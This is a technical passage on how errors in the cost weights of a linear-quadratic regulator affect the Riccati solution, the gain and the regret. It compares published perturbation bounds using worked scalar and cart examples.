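Each column of predictions adds up to zero apart from rounding, because raising all three weights by 10% is only a change of scale.

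The velocity weight hardly affects the velocity entry and mainly weakens the response to position. A designer who suspects the velocity weight when the cart brakes badly may therefore be wrong.

The reason becomes clear once the policy is written in terms of p + v, the position at the next step, which the present input can no longer change:

u = -0.382(p + v) - 0.854v.

A higher velocity weight makes the controller push the cart less strongly towards the target and damp its motion more strongly. With a 10% higher weight, the two coefficients become -0.375 and -0.859. The velocity entry of K is their sum, and the two changes nearly cancel in it.

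Some errors in Q change neither entry of the gain, such as the multiples of v² + 2pv in Zhang and Ringh's example. For dQ = [0, 1; 1, 1], the Lyapunov equation gives dP = [-1, 0; 0, 0]. The second row of dP is zero, so B'dP and dK are zero too. Adding a small multiple of 2pv to the cost therefore moves the gain as far as adding the same multiple of v², but in the opposite direction.

Both eigenvalues of L are 0.382, as in the scalar example, so the eigenvalues of the Lyapunov operator are also the same. But P is much more sensitive: in the spectral norm, which measures the most a matrix can stretch a vector, an error of size 1 in Q can change P by as much as 4.83, compared with 1.17 in the scalar case. Konstantinov and colleagues compute this number by solving the Lyapunov equation with dQ equal to the identity matrix and taking the norm of the solution.

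The difference comes from the motion before the deviation dies out. A cart that starts at position 1 with velocity 1 coasts to position 2 before the first push changes its position, and the error in the cost function applies to that excursion too. Eigenvalues describe only the eventual decay, so a designer who looks at them alone can underestimate the sensitivity.

Lowering the position weight brings the loop nearer to instability. At a weight of 0.01, the gain is K = [-0.05, -0.8] and the larger eigenvalue of L is 0.93. Adding another 0.01 to the weight moves the position entry of K from -0.050 to -0.070, whereas the same addition to the original weight of 1 would move it by 0.0014. Subtracting 0.01 would make the weight zero, and the cost would then no longer depend on how far the cart has drifted.

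### From sensitivity studies to condition numbers

Researchers have studied sensitivity in optimal control for nearly as long as the linear-quadratic regulator has existed. *On the Robustness of the Linear Quadratic Regulator via Perturbation Analysis* (Chen, 2014) lists Barnett and Storey's 1966 article on the insensitivity of optimal linear systems to persistent changes in their parameters.

Tesfatsion (1978), in *Parameter-Sensitivity Study for a Linear-Quadratic Control Problem with Random State Coefficients*, included the cost weights among the parameters she studied. Earlier studies had mostly treated either an infinite horizon or one or two periods, and she worked out the signs of the derivatives for any finite number of periods. Her system has one state, and the noise multiplies the state instead of adding to it, so the optimal gain depends on the variance of the noise, unlike in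 the standard problem.

Tesfatsion found the same signs as in the scalar example above. She also proved that the control's derivatives with respect to the state and control weights, each multiplied by its weight, sum to zero. This is the same scale invariance, in a finite-horizon problem with a different kind of noise. The weights are also related to the model, because the optimal BK depends on the state weight and B² only through their product. A designer who overestimates the input's effect, B, by 1% therefore plans for the same BK as one who overestimates the state weight by about 2%.

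Numerical analysts asked how far a computed P could be wrong when its data contained measurement or rounding errors, and they summarised the answer in a condition number. Higham, Konstantinov and colleagues (2004) warn in *The Sensitivity of Computational Control Problems* that people often confuse conditioning with the stability of an algorithm. Conditioning is a property of the problem, so a better algorithm cannot remove this sensitivity.

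The relative condition number of P is the largest relative change in P per unit of relative error in the data, in the limit of very small errors. For matrices, this maximum is taken over all directions of error. If the condition number is 50, an error of 0.01% in the data can change P by up to about 0.5%. In the scalar example, the condition number for errors in Q alone is 1.171 × 1/1.618 = 0.72.

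According to Chen, Rice gave a general theory of condition in 1966 and Byers applied it rigorously to the Riccati equation in 1985. Kenney and Hewer then related the condition number to the damping of the closed loop, in work that includes *The Sensitivity of the Algebraic and Differential Riccati Equations* (1990). Gahinet and Laub published *Computable Bounds for the Sensitivity of the Algebraic Riccati Equation* the same year. This work mainly concerned the continuous-time equation. Konstantinov and colleagues noted that nobody had studied the discrete-time equation in comparable depth, so they supplied the theory for it.

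They tested their linear estimate on a family of problems with three states. In the best-conditioned problems, the estimate was a little over twice the actual change in P. In the worst-conditioned ones, it was close for tiny errors, but for the largest errors it gave a limit of 720% when P changed by 18%. They describe the actual change as near the prediction in all cases, but the figures for the largest errors do not support this. More usefully, they caution that when errors are not small, the formula may produce a number even if the perturbed equation has no suitable solution.

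A perturbed Q must still be symmetric and positive semidefinite, but earlier definitions of the condition number used the worst error without imposing these constraints. In *On the Sensitivity of Algebraic Riccati Equations*, Sun derived an explicit formula that includes the constraints and found that they don't change the condition number. Byers's simpler approximation, which adds separate terms for Q, A and BR^(-1)B', is between one and three times Sun's number.

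Sun also recomputed an example from Byers with two inputs, where

R = [1 + 10^(-m), 1; 1, 1].

As m grows, the penalty on applying equal and opposite inputs falls almost to zero, and the relative condition number rises from about 50 at m = 0 to 6.6 million at m = 5. Designers should take this case seriously because at m = 5, an error of 0.00001 in the first entry of R doubles that penalty, and nobody specifies weights that accurately.

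Chen reports similar growth as the control weight approaches zero. In a continuous-time example with two states and one input, lowering the weight from 0.1 to 0.000001 raises the overall condition number from 4.3 to about 2,960. In a model of two rolling carts, it rises from 133 to 8.2 billion over a wider range of weights. Almost all of the growth in the cart model comes from the condition number for BR^(-1)B', while the condition number for Q stays below 2.

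In these two examples, cheap control does not make the controller extremely sensitive to errors in R. The first has a single input, and in the second both inputs push the same cart in the same way, so an error in R can only rescale BR^(-1)B'. The condition number measures the worst case over every possible change in that matrix, including many that only an error in B could cause.

Errors that only rescale R have a limited effect on P in any LQR problem. P is the accumulated state cost plus the accumulated effort cost. To first order, a 1% change in the scale of R changes only the effort part, by 1%, so P changes by at most 1%, whatever the condition number.

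The gain needs a separate check because these condition numbers describe P, and Chen leaves the link from P to the gain for future work. In the first example, which has a closed-form gain, raising the control weight by 10% from 0.000001 lowers both entries of the gain by just under 5%.

An error in Q can do more damage in the same example. The true cost penalizes only the squared difference between the two states. Adding a weight of 0.001 on the first state alone moves the entries of the gain by 0.8% and 2%, which is eight and twenty times the relative size of the error, and raises the damping coefficient of the closed loop by 22%. The small weight on control makes the controller sensitive to a small penalty on something that the true cost does not penalize.

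Gudmundsson, Kenney and Laub (1996), in *Sensitivity of algebraic Riccati equations*, consider standard norm-based bounds inherently conservative and propose alternative measures that can model particular kinds of uncertainty in the data. The derivative formulas already let a designer model particular errors in the cost by choosing a dQ and dR that represent a plausible mistake, such as a wrong weight on velocity or an omitted cross term, and computing the resulting dK. A large condition number is a good reason to test more such errors, especially small added penalties on states or combinations of inputs that the design cost barely penalizes.

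## Guaranteed bounds for errors of a known size

The derivatives of P and K describe what happens as the error shrinks to zero, but a designer's error has a definite size. Suppose Q falls from 1 to 0 in the scalar example. Extrapolating from the derivatives gives K = -0.447, which keeps the loop comfortably stable. The optimal gain is actually 0, which lets the state drift away. At Q = -0.1, which an unconstrained regression can easily return, the Riccati equation has no real solution, yet the extrapolation still gives P = 0.33.

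A guaranteed bound consists of a limit and a constant. For every error ε below the limit, the new P exists and differs from the old one by at most the constant times ε. Most published proofs follow Konstantinov and colleagues in treating the change in P as the fixed point of a map.

### The fixed-point proof

Let ΔQ and ΔR be the errors in the weights, P + X the new Riccati solution and K + ΔK the new optimal gain. In the new problem, using the old gain K for one step costs x'ΔK'M̂ΔK x more than the optimum, where M̂ = R + ΔR + B'(P + X)B. This is the one-step formula from the last two sections, applied to the new cost. Therefore

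Q + ΔQ + K'(R + ΔR)K + L'(P + X)L = P + X + ΔK'M̂ΔK.

Subtracting the old Riccati equation, P = Q + K'RK + L'PL, leaves

X - L'XL = E - ΔK'M̂ΔK, with E = ΔQ + K'ΔR K.

Without its last term, this equation is the Lyapunov equation for dP. The last term is the reduction in cost from re-optimising the gain, and it is never negative. The linear prediction is therefore a guaranteed upper bound on the new P for an error in the cost of any size, but a lower bound is harder to find.

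The gain formula also has an exact version:

ΔK = -M̂^(-1)(ΔR K + B'XL).

It differs from the derivative formula only in using the new weights and the new P inside the inverse.

To keep the algebra short, take ΔR = 0. Substituting for ΔK then gives

X - L'XL = ΔQ - H(X), with H(X) = L'XB (R + B'(P + X)B)^(-1) B'XL.

The unknown X appears on both sides of the equation. Let Φ(X) be the matrix obtained by putting a guess X into the right-hand side and solving the Lyapunov equation. The true change in P is a fixed point of this map, a matrix with Φ(X) = X. In the scalar example with Q doubled, starting from X = 0 gives the linear prediction, 1.171. Applying the map three more times gives 1.109, 1.1145 and 1.1140, and the last value matches the true change to four decimals.

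The proof has to show that the map settles down like this without running it. Write ‖·‖ for the spectral norm, and let c be the most by which solving the Lyapunov equation can magnify its right-hand side. For any guess with ‖X‖ at most r,

‖Φ(X)‖ ≤ c(‖ΔQ‖ + h r²), with h = ‖L‖² ‖BR^(-1)B'‖.

If the right-hand side is no larger than r, the map sends the ball of radius r into itself. This condition holds for r = 2c‖ΔQ‖ whenever 4c²h‖ΔQ‖ is at most 1, because the quadratic term is then at most r/2.

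The next step is to show that Φ is a contraction, meaning that it reduces the distance between any two guesses in the ball by at least a fixed factor. H is quadratic in X, so this holds if the ball is small enough. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one fixed point in the ball. Only one symmetric solution keeps P + X positive semidefinite, so the fixed point must be the true change, and its norm is at most r.

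The guesses must keep P + X positive semidefinite, which is guaranteed if r is at most the smallest eigenvalue of P. Several theorems therefore assume that this eigenvalue is at least 1. If P is positive definite, scaling Q and R together can always make this true.

In the scalar example, c is 1.171 and h is 0.146. For a 10% error in Q, the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality is 0.1195. The true change is 0.1180 when Q falls and 0.1162 when it rises, so the method itself need not give a loose bound. The argument works for every error below 100%, the point at which Q reaches zero.

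The bound is more conservative with two states. For the cart with stage cost p² + 2v² + u², c is 4.83 and h is 2.19, so the condition 4c²h‖ΔQ‖ ≤ 1 allows errors only up to 0.005, although the problem would stay well-posed if the position weight fell by any amount less than 1. Much of the conservatism comes from the bound on H, which replaces R + B'(P + X)B, here about 6.9, with R, which is 1.

### Transient growth

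The published theorems don't use c directly. They bound it with a quantity called τ, which measures how far the powers of L can grow before they decay:

τ(L, ρ) = the largest value of ‖L^k‖ / ρ^k over k = 0, 1, 2, ...

In other words, ‖L^k‖ never exceeds τρ^k. The decay rate ρ must be at least the largest eigenvalue magnitude of L, and below 1 for the bound to be useful. Since the Lyapunov solution is a sum over powers of L, its magnification is at most

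τ²(1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + ...) = τ²/(1 - ρ²).

In the scalar example, τ = 1 at ρ = 0.382, and this formula gives the exact value, 1.171. The cart's closed-loop matrix has the same eigenvalue, 0.382, but its first four powers have norms 1.48, 1.08, 0.61 and 0.31, so the first step stretches some states by almost half. A small ρ requires a large τ to cover these early steps, and a large ρ makes 1 - ρ² small. τ²/(1 - ρ²) is smallest near ρ = 0.73, where τ is 2.04 and the formula gives 8.8, compared with the exact value of 4.83.

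At ρ = 0.382 the cart has no finite τ. L has a repeated eigenvalue and only one independent eigenvector, so ‖L^k‖ decays like k times 0.382^k. Mania and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the user choose a larger ρ. Huang and Zhu fix ρ at the largest eigenvalue magnitude and assume that τ is finite, so their bound is infinite for this cart.

### Which errors the theorems allow

Mania and colleagues allow A, B and Q to be wrong by up to ε and treat R as known. They included Q because of the hidden-state problem. They charge for the measurements, with a cost y'Qy, so the weight on the state is C'QC, and a designer who has estimated C from data gets that weight slightly wrong even if Q itself is exact. Their bound is

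‖X‖ ≤ constant × ε × τ²/(1 - ρ²) × (1 + ‖A‖)²(1 + ‖P‖)²(1 + ‖B‖)(1 + ‖R^(-1)‖).

The theorem requires a stabilisable system, a positive definite R and observability. Observability is stronger than detectability because every mode must affect the state cost, including modes that decay on their own. The limit on ε shrinks at least as fast as (1 - ρ²)²/τ⁴, so the guarantee covers only smaller and smaller errors as the loop approaches instability.

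No single constant works for all systems. Mania and colleagues point out that an input can stabilise a random walk even if its effect ε is tiny, but not if it has no effect, so an error of size ε can leave the problem without a solution. Errors in the cost have a similar effect. In the scalar system, P is close to √Q when Q is small, so reducing Q from ε to 0 changes P by about √ε, which is 1/√ε times the error.

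Jadbabaie, Shah and Sinclair (2024), in *Multi-Objective LQR with Linear Scalarization*, extended the theorem to errors in R as well. They needed this extension to show that solving the problem for a finite grid of weights covers the trade-offs between several objectives. Their proof follows the same steps and adds a bound on the change in R^(-1). This bound uses the inverses of both the old and the new R, so the user needs to know how small the new control weight can get. They also assume that Q is positive definite before and after the change. This excludes a cart whose cost penalises position but not velocity, a case that Mania and colleagues' theorem allows.

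Mania and colleagues give a second proof that does not use a contraction. They choose inputs for the perturbed system that return it to the original system's state every few steps. The cost of these inputs is an upper bound on the new optimal cost, and exchanging the two systems gives the lower bound. The system must be controllable, meaning that inputs can steer it from any state to any other. For a slightly unstable system with two inputs, one of which has a small effect b, the first proof gives a bound that grows like 1/b⁴ and the second gives one that grows like 1/b³. The theorem covers errors in A and B, but the proof can be extended to errors in Q.

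Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration Is Optimal for Online LQR*, used what *A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations* describes as a "self-bounding ODE method", where ODE stands for ordinary differential equation. The general idea is easy to illustrate with an error in Q. Change Q gradually to its new value, and at each point along the way apply the derivative formula, which is exact there. If no eigenvalue of Q falls below q on the way, the sum in that formula is at most (ε/q)‖P‖, because P already contains the same sum weighted by Q. P therefore limits its own rate of change, and the total change is at most

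(e^(ε/q) - 1)‖P‖.

For a 10% error in the scalar example, this version of the bound gives 0.190, compared with a true change of 0.118. It does not require τ or a small ball, but it becomes useless as q approaches zero.

*A Frequency Domain Approach*, published in 2026, keeps the old gain and uses it on the new problem. The new optimal cost cannot exceed the cost of that gain, so the proof only has to compare two closed loops with the same controller. It measures their stability by

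ĉ = the largest value of ‖(zI - L)^(-1)‖ over complex z with |z| ≥ 1,

which is the most that the loop can amplify a steady oscillating disturbance. In the scalar example ĉ is 1/(1 - 0.382) = 1.618. Standard software computes it for larger systems, so the user does not need to choose a ρ.

This theorem assumes only detectability, so it covers systems with a mode that decays without control and has no effect on the cost. In such systems, P has a zero eigenvalue and Mania and colleagues' assumptions fail. The theorem requires R to be the same in both problems. It measures the error in Q through a matrix C with Q = C'C, which is a square root of Q, not the sensor matrix. This makes a large difference when a weight is zero, because raising the weight to 0.0001 changes its square root by 0.01, a hundred times as much.

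### Checking the bound for cost errors

Huang and Zhu allow errors in Q, R and a linear term d'x in the stage cost, and treat A and B as known. Their theorem is the closest match to a designer who trusts the model but not the cost. For a discounted objective, Proposition 1 of their paper has the form ‖X‖ ≤ Γ1‖ΔQ‖ + Γ2‖ΔR‖, with

Γ1 = 4β²τ²/(1 - βρ²),

Γ2 = Γ1 ‖A‖²(‖P‖ + 1)²‖R^(-1)‖²‖B‖² / (1 - ‖R^(-1)‖).

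As printed, the denominator of Γ2 is positive only if ‖R^(-1)‖ is below 1. In the scalar example, R = 1, so the formula divides by zero. In the paper's own example, R is half the identity matrix, so ‖R^(-1)‖ is 2 and Γ2 is negative. The printed limit on ε contains the same factor and is also negative, so the proposition doesn't cover any error in that example.

Multiplying the paper's whole cost by 4 fixes this by making R twice the identity, and it leaves the policy unchanged. Another fix is to use the lemma behind the formula, which has the denominator 1 - ‖R^(-1)ΔR‖. That denominator is positive whenever the relative error in R is small, but the authors replaced it with the smaller 1 - ‖R^(-1)‖ after assuming that ‖ΔR‖ is below 1.

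The factor β² in Γ1 is more serious because it makes the bound false for heavily discounted problems. As β approaches zero, the future stops mattering and P approaches Q, so an error in Q changes P by the same amount, yet Γ1 approaches zero. In the scalar case, the true slope is 1/(1 - βL²) and the printed slope is 4β²/(1 - βL²), so the bound fails for sufficiently small errors whenever β is below one half. At β = 0.4, for example, the true slope is 1.20 and the printed slope is 0.77.

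The slip occurs in the proof, where an intermediate inequality has β² on the terms for R but not on ‖ΔQ‖, and the next step factors β² out of the whole sum. Removing β² from Γ1 but keeping it in Γ2 corrects this. The slip does no harm at β = 0.9, the value in the paper's example, where 4β² is 3.24. The limit on ε also needs correcting, because the printed version multiplies by τ²/(1 - βρ²) but the proof requires dividing by it.

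With these repairs, the theorem gives comparatively tight bounds. When the scalar example uses average cost and both weights are doubled, Γ1 is 4.7 and Γ2 is 42, while the true slopes are 1.17 and 0.447. Multiplying the weights by 10 instead of 2 reduces Γ2 to 15 without changing the controller, so part of the bound depends on the designer's choice of cost units.

The linear term adds a constant offset k to the policy, which becomes u = Kx + k. In the scalar example with average cost, adding d·x to the stage cost gives k = -0.309d and moves the target from 0 to -d/2, while K stays the same. Huang and Zhu's constants bound the offset at 12.9 times the error in d, about 42 times the true value. Offsets matter because the attack in their simulated-vehicle experiment caused damage by changing k and left the gain K almost unchanged.

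### How loose the bounds are

The table applies the theorems to the scalar example. The slope is the change in P per unit of error when every listed matrix is wrong by the same small amount, in the worst combination of directions. Mania and colleagues' first theorem and Jadbabaie and colleagues' theorem leave a universal constant unspecified, so the table uses the constants from their proofs. The last column is the largest error for which each proof's conditions hold.

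| Theorem | Matrices with errors | Guaranteed slope | True slope | Largest error covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania and colleagues, fixed point | A, B, Q | 770 | 3.5 | 0.00001 |
| Mania and colleagues, steering inputs | A, B | 414 | 2.3 | 0.002 |
| Huang and Zhu, repaired, costs doubled | Q, R | 47 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| Jadbabaie and colleagues | A, B, Q, R | 8,200 | 4.0 | 0.000001 |
| *A Frequency Domain Approach* | A, B, √Q | 10,600 | 4.7 | 0.013 |

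The slope in the last row comes from

α = ‖R^(-1)‖(‖B‖ + 1)(‖P‖ + 1)(‖A‖ + 1) = 10.47,

f₀ = 2ĉ(1 + α)[1 + 8ĉ + 4ĉ(‖√Q‖ + ‖√R‖α)] = 3,274.

The bound is (2√(‖P‖ + 1) + εf₀)εf₀, which is 10,600ε for tiny errors. If only √Q is wrong, the true slope is 2.34. The theorem requires ε to be below 0.5/(2ĉ(1 + α)) = 0.013 and below a second limit, which ensures ĉ at most doubles. The paper gives no formula for the second limit, but ĉ hardly changes over the allowed range in this example, so 0.013 is the limit that matters.

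At an error of 0.01, the squared term dominates. The theorem then guarantees that P, which is 1.618, changes by no more than 1,178, while the true change is 0.023.

Most of this looseness comes from one step in the proof of the lower bound. Applying the old gain to the new problem gives an upper bound on the new P with a slope of 54, valid up to an error of 0.19. The lower bound requires the same argument with the problems exchanged, so its constants depend on the new problem's gain and stability, which the user doesn't know. The proof uses worst-case values computed from the old problem instead, which raises the slope about two-hundredfold. For errors in the cost function alone, the linear prediction is already an upper bound, so even the slope of 54 is unnecessary.

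The fixed-point theorems lose most of their precision by bounding each matrix separately. They multiply the matrices' norms as if every matrix had the same worst direction, and they add 1 to many of the norms to keep the formula short. Mania and colleagues say they preferred a concise expression to a sharp one. The ranges lose the most precision because the contraction condition multiplies even more of these factors than the slope does.

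Passing from P to K adds another layer. The optimal input minimises a quadratic function that curves at least as steeply as R, so a change in the function's slope can move the minimum only by that change divided by the smallest eigenvalue of R. From this, Mania and colleagues obtain

‖ΔK‖ ≤ 7(1 + max{‖A‖, ‖B‖, ‖P‖, ‖K‖})³ × the bound on ‖X‖,

if R's smallest eigenvalue is at least 1. The factor is 126 in the scalar example, whereas for a small error in Q the gain really moves by 0.146 times the change in P. Huang and Zhu's factor is 3.2, although their term for R also has a misplaced β. The exact formula for ΔK is just as easy to use as either bound.

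### Certifying a particular controller

These theorems are useful mainly in proving other results. They show that a small enough error in the cost leaves the problem solvable and changes P and K at most in proportion to the error. If a learner's error in the weights falls like 1/√N with N observations, its error in the gain eventually falls at the same rate. This reasoning works with any finite constant, whether 2.34 or 10,600.

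The constants in these bounds also grow under the conditions already shown to make a controller sensitive, but the powers in the formulas are a less reliable guide to how fast sensitivity grows. For a scalar loop with L = 0.99, the frequency-domain bound grows with ĉ², which is 10,000, while the magnification in the Lyapunov equation is about 50.

None of the five is suitable for certifying a particular controller whose weights may be off by 10%. In the scalar example, only the repaired version of Huang and Zhu's theorem covers an error of that size, and only if the error is confined to Q. When A and B are known, a much better method is to solve the Riccati equation twice, once with Q - εI and once with Q + εI, where I is the identity matrix and ε is the largest possible spectral norm of the symmetric error in Q. The two solutions are lower and upper bounds on the new P, because the error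 lies between -εI and εI, and raising the weights raises the cost of every policy and therefore the optimal cost. If R is also uncertain, it is lowered with Q in the first calculation and raised with Q in the second.

In the scalar example with Q between 0.9 and 1.1, P lies between 1.5 and 1.734 and can reach both limits. For the cart, an error of 0.1 in Q changes P by at most 0.486 in norm, and subtracting 0.1 from both state weights produces exactly this change. The fixed-point argument, even with the cart's own c and h, applied only to errors up to 0.005.

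The exact formula for ΔK converts this into a guaranteed bound on the change in the gain. When R is known, the bound is ‖B‖‖X‖‖L‖ divided by the smallest possible value of R + B'(P + X)B. For the cart, this is 0.486 × 1.48/6.55 = 0.11. The worst case estimated from the derivatives is about 0.026, so the bound is about four times too large, but it is still tight enough to be useful for a gain of norm 1.29.

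The method requires Q - εI to be positive semidefinite and the problem to remain detectable. It therefore gives no guarantee for the earlier cart if its position weight of 0.01 may be off by 0.01. No sharper theorem can give one either, so the designer has to establish that the weight is above zero.

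## Computing the performance lost, and choosing a gain for a range of costs

A bound on the change in the gain becomes useful once the designer can convert it into an increase in the true cost. For linear-quadratic problems, an exact formula does this, and it shows that moderate errors in the weights often raise the true cost only slightly. The formula also helps a designer who knows only a range for the weights choose one gain.

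### An exact formula for regret

Let P, K and M = R + B'PB all come from the true cost. The earlier telescoping argument reduces that cost, over stable policies, to a constant plus the penalty (u - Kx)'M(u - Kx). The constant is tr(PW), the optimal average cost, so the average penalty is the regret. If the controller in use is u = K1x, this becomes

regret = tr[Σ (K1 - K)'M(K1 - K)],

where Σ is the covariance of the state under K1. It solves Σ = L1ΣL1' + W, with L1 = A + BK1.

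In the scalar example, doubling Q by mistake gives K1 = -0.732 instead of K = -0.618, and the variance of the state is 1.077. The regret is 1.077 × 2.618 × 0.114² = 0.037, or 2.3% of the optimal cost.

Fazel, Ge and colleagues proved a version of this identity in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018), while studying learners that improve a gain step by step from simulated costs. In *Sample Complexity of Data-Driven Stochastic LQR with Multiplicative Uncertainty* (2020), Coppens and Patrinos used the corresponding identity for systems where noise multiplies the state and the input.

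The formula is exact for errors of any size, as long as K1 stabilises the loop. For small errors, the change in the gain is proportional to the error in the weights, and the regret is proportional to the square of that change, so halving the error in the weights cuts the regret to about a quarter. In the scalar example, an error of dQ gives a regret of about 0.089 dQ², so a 10% error in Q gives a regret of about 0.055% of the optimal cost. The exact figures are 0.049% when Q is too high and 0.063% when it is too low.

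Mania and colleagues used the same identity to show that regret is also quadratic in the errors in A and B. If the estimation error falls like 1/√N with N samples, the regret falls like 1/N. Coppens and Patrinos obtained the same rate for a designer who estimates the covariance of the multiplicative noise.

The last step of the proof by Mania and colleagues needs only a bound on the change in P, so it works for errors in Q too. But the constants are very conservative. In the scalar example, their theorem limits the regret to 1.35 million times the square of the bound on the change in P, and it applies only if that bound is below 0.0009. For a small error in Q, the true factor is 0.065.

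Mania and colleagues also compare their result with a robust controller by Dean and colleagues, which is designed to allow for model error. The robust controller's guaranteed regret shrinks only in proportion to the error, but its guarantee covers much larger errors. In the scalar example it holds for errors in A and B up to 0.076, whereas the quadratic guarantee holds only up to a few millionths. Mania and colleagues conclude that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate and that treating the estimates as exact is better once the errors are small.

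When the state is hidden, they again find that regret is quadratic in the model error, with even larger constants. An error in the cost alone is simpler, because the Kalman filter stays correct. The exact formula still holds if Σ is the covariance of the estimate x̂ instead of the state. In the scalar example with a noisy sensor, doubling Q still adds 0.037 to the cost, but this is only 1.6% of the optimal cost because estimation error raises the optimum to 2.236.

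### What a wrong weight costs

The table shows the scalar example for different design values of Q. The true cost is x² + u² throughout.

| Design Q | Gain | Variance of the state | Average squared effort | True cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | -0.095 | 5.52 | 0.05 | 5.57 | 244% |
| 0.1 | -0.270 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 2.30 | 42% |
| 0.5 | -0.500 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | -0.600 | 1.190 | 0.429 | 1.619 | 0.06% |
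| 1 | -0.618 | 1.171 | 0.447 | 1.618 | 0% |
| 1.1 | -0.634 | 1.154 | 0.464 | 1.619 | 0.05% |
| 2 | -0.732 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 1.65 | 2.3% |
| 10 | -0.916 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 14% |
| Infinite | -1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 24% |

Between half and double the true weight, the error hardly matters. Outside that range, a weight that is too low does far more harm than one that is too high. As Q rises without limit, the gain only approaches -1, so the average squared effort never exceeds 1. As Q falls towards zero, the gain approaches 0, deviations persist longer, and the variance grows without limit, roughly as 1/(2√Q).

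The difference in extra cost between the two mistakes depends on the system. If A is 0.5, deviations die out without control, so a design weight near zero raises the cost by at most 18% and an infinite one by 10%. If A is 1.2, even a tiny weight gives a stabilising gain, so the increase approaches only 90% as the weight falls towards zero. An infinite weight raises the cost by 25%.

Setting the state weight too high can also cause a large percentage loss. If the true Q is 0.01 and the designer uses 1, the cost rises from 0.105 to 0.459. This 337% increase is larger than the percentage increase from the opposite mistake in the table, but the absolute loss is 0.35, compared with 3.95. Whether a designer should favour a high state weight therefore depends on how much a large percentage loss matters when the optimal cost is tiny.

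### A bound from relative error

The exact formula requires the true cost. If the designer knows only that the design cost is close to it, a short argument still limits the damage. Suppose the true stage cost c is never negative and the design cost ĉ satisfies

(1 - d)c ≤ ĉ ≤ (1 + d)c

at every state and input, for some d below 1. Write J for a policy's average true cost and Ĵ for its average design cost. Let π̂ be the policy that is optimal for the design cost, and π the one that is optimal for the true cost. Then

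(1 - d)J(π̂) ≤ Ĵ(π̂) ≤ Ĵ(π) ≤ (1 + d)J(π).

The outer inequalities follow from the assumption, and the middle one holds because π̂ minimises the design cost. Dividing by 1 - d gives

J(π̂) ≤ (1 + d)/(1 - d) × the optimal cost.

The bound does not require linear dynamics, a quadratic cost or a small error. It also covers a controller that only approximately minimises the design cost. If the controller's design cost is within 5% of the minimum, the right-hand side of the bound is multiplied by 1.05.

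For small d, the bound allows an extra cost of about 2d, whereas the actual loss in an LQR problem is quadratic in d. A slightly longer argument gives a bound that is also quadratic in d if the system is linear, both costs are quadratic and the inputs are unconstrained.

When both controllers run against the same noise, the truly optimal one produces a trajectory of states and inputs z, and the other produces z + v. The true cost is quadratic, so it defines an inner product ⟨·,·⟩ between trajectories, and the optimal cost is ⟨z,z⟩. Because z is optimal, ⟨z,v⟩ = 0; otherwise, adding some small multiple of v to z would lower the cost. The regret is therefore ⟨v,v⟩, which also equals ⟨z+v,v⟩.

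The design controller satisfies the same condition for the design cost, whose inner product of z + v with v is zero. The two inner products differ by at most d times the lengths of the two trajectories, as measured by the true cost. Hence

⟨v,v⟩ ≤ d √⟨z+v,z+v⟩ √⟨v,v⟩.

Dividing by √⟨v,v⟩ and squaring shows that the regret is at most d² times the true cost of the controller in use. That cost is therefore at most 1/(1 - d²) times the optimum.

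In the next table, d is the relative error after rescaling the design cost to make the error as small as possible.

| Design Q | d | Extra cost allowed by the general bound | Extra cost allowed by the quadratic bound | Actual extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.048 | 10% | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 100% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.818 | 900% | 203% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 9,900% | 2,450% | 244% |

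The quadratic bound is about five times too high for the smaller errors, which is close enough to be useful. The general bound is far looser here, but it can be exact when the controller must choose among a few fixed options. Both bounds can be far too high when the error is harmless. For example, the telescoped cost x² - xu + 0.5u² gives the right gain and no regret, but the general bound allows a regret of 585% and the quadratic bound 125%.

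Neither bound works if the design cost omits a term. Suppose the true cost for the cart is p² + 2v² + u² and the designer omits the velocity term. At a state with velocity but no deviation in position, the design cost is zero and the true cost is positive, so d is 1 and both bounds are infinite. But the actual loss is only 2.7%. The omission changes the gain from [-0.382, -1.236] to [-0.481, -1.250], which raises the true cost from 9.09 to 9.33 when position and velocity have independent noise of variance 1. Omitting the state term in the scalar example also makes d equal to 1, but there the state drifts away and the loss has no limit.

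A different bound can distinguish these cases. If the true cost is the design cost plus an omitted term that is never negative, the regret is at most the average of the omitted term under the controller in use, because no other policy can lower the design cost. For the cart, the average of 2v² is 3.40, far above the actual regret of 0.24. But an engineer can measure the average while the controller runs, without computing the optimal controller. If it is small compared with the average design cost, redesigning the controller to include the omitted term can't reduce the true cost by much.

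### Small changes in the total, larger ones in its parts

Regret measures the change in total cost, which can be small even when the parts of that cost change more. If the design Q is 0.9 instead of 1, the total rises by only 0.06%, because a 4.2% fall in the average squared effort almost offsets a 1.7% rise in the variance of the state.

At the optimum, a small change in the gain has no first-order effect on the total. The effects on the parts must add up to zero, but each part can still change in proportion to the error. Jadbabaie and colleagues give an exact formula for this. If Qi and Ri are the weights of one part of the cost, and Pi is that part's cost-to-go under the optimal gain K, changing the gain from K to K1 = K + ΔK changes the part by

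2 tr[Σ ΔK'Ei] + tr[Σ ΔK'(Ri + B'PiB)ΔK], with Ei = RiK + B'PiL,

for noise of any covariance W. Their version is for independent noise of equal variance in every state. The first trace is linear in ΔK, and it disappears for every change in the gain only if Ei is zero, which means that K is also optimal for that part alone. For the variance in the example, the linear term is 0.0192 and the quadratic one is 0.0005.

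This matters when one part of the cost represents safety. Suppose the state must stay within four standard deviations of its target, with the standard deviation computed under the correct controller. With Gaussian noise, designing with Q = 0.9 increases the chance of being outside that limit at any moment by about 15%. With Q = 0.5, the chance almost triples, although the total cost rises by only 3%. The safety term therefore needs a separate check even when regret is low.

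Jadbabaie and colleagues' main theorem also shows that every part of the cost changes at most in proportion to the error in the weights, provided the error is small enough. This isn't true of multi-objective problems in general, where nearby weights can lead to very different trade-offs. The theorem assumes that every part has positive weights on all states and all inputs, so it excludes a safety term that depends on the state alone. The exact formula doesn't need that assumption.

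### Sweeping the weights

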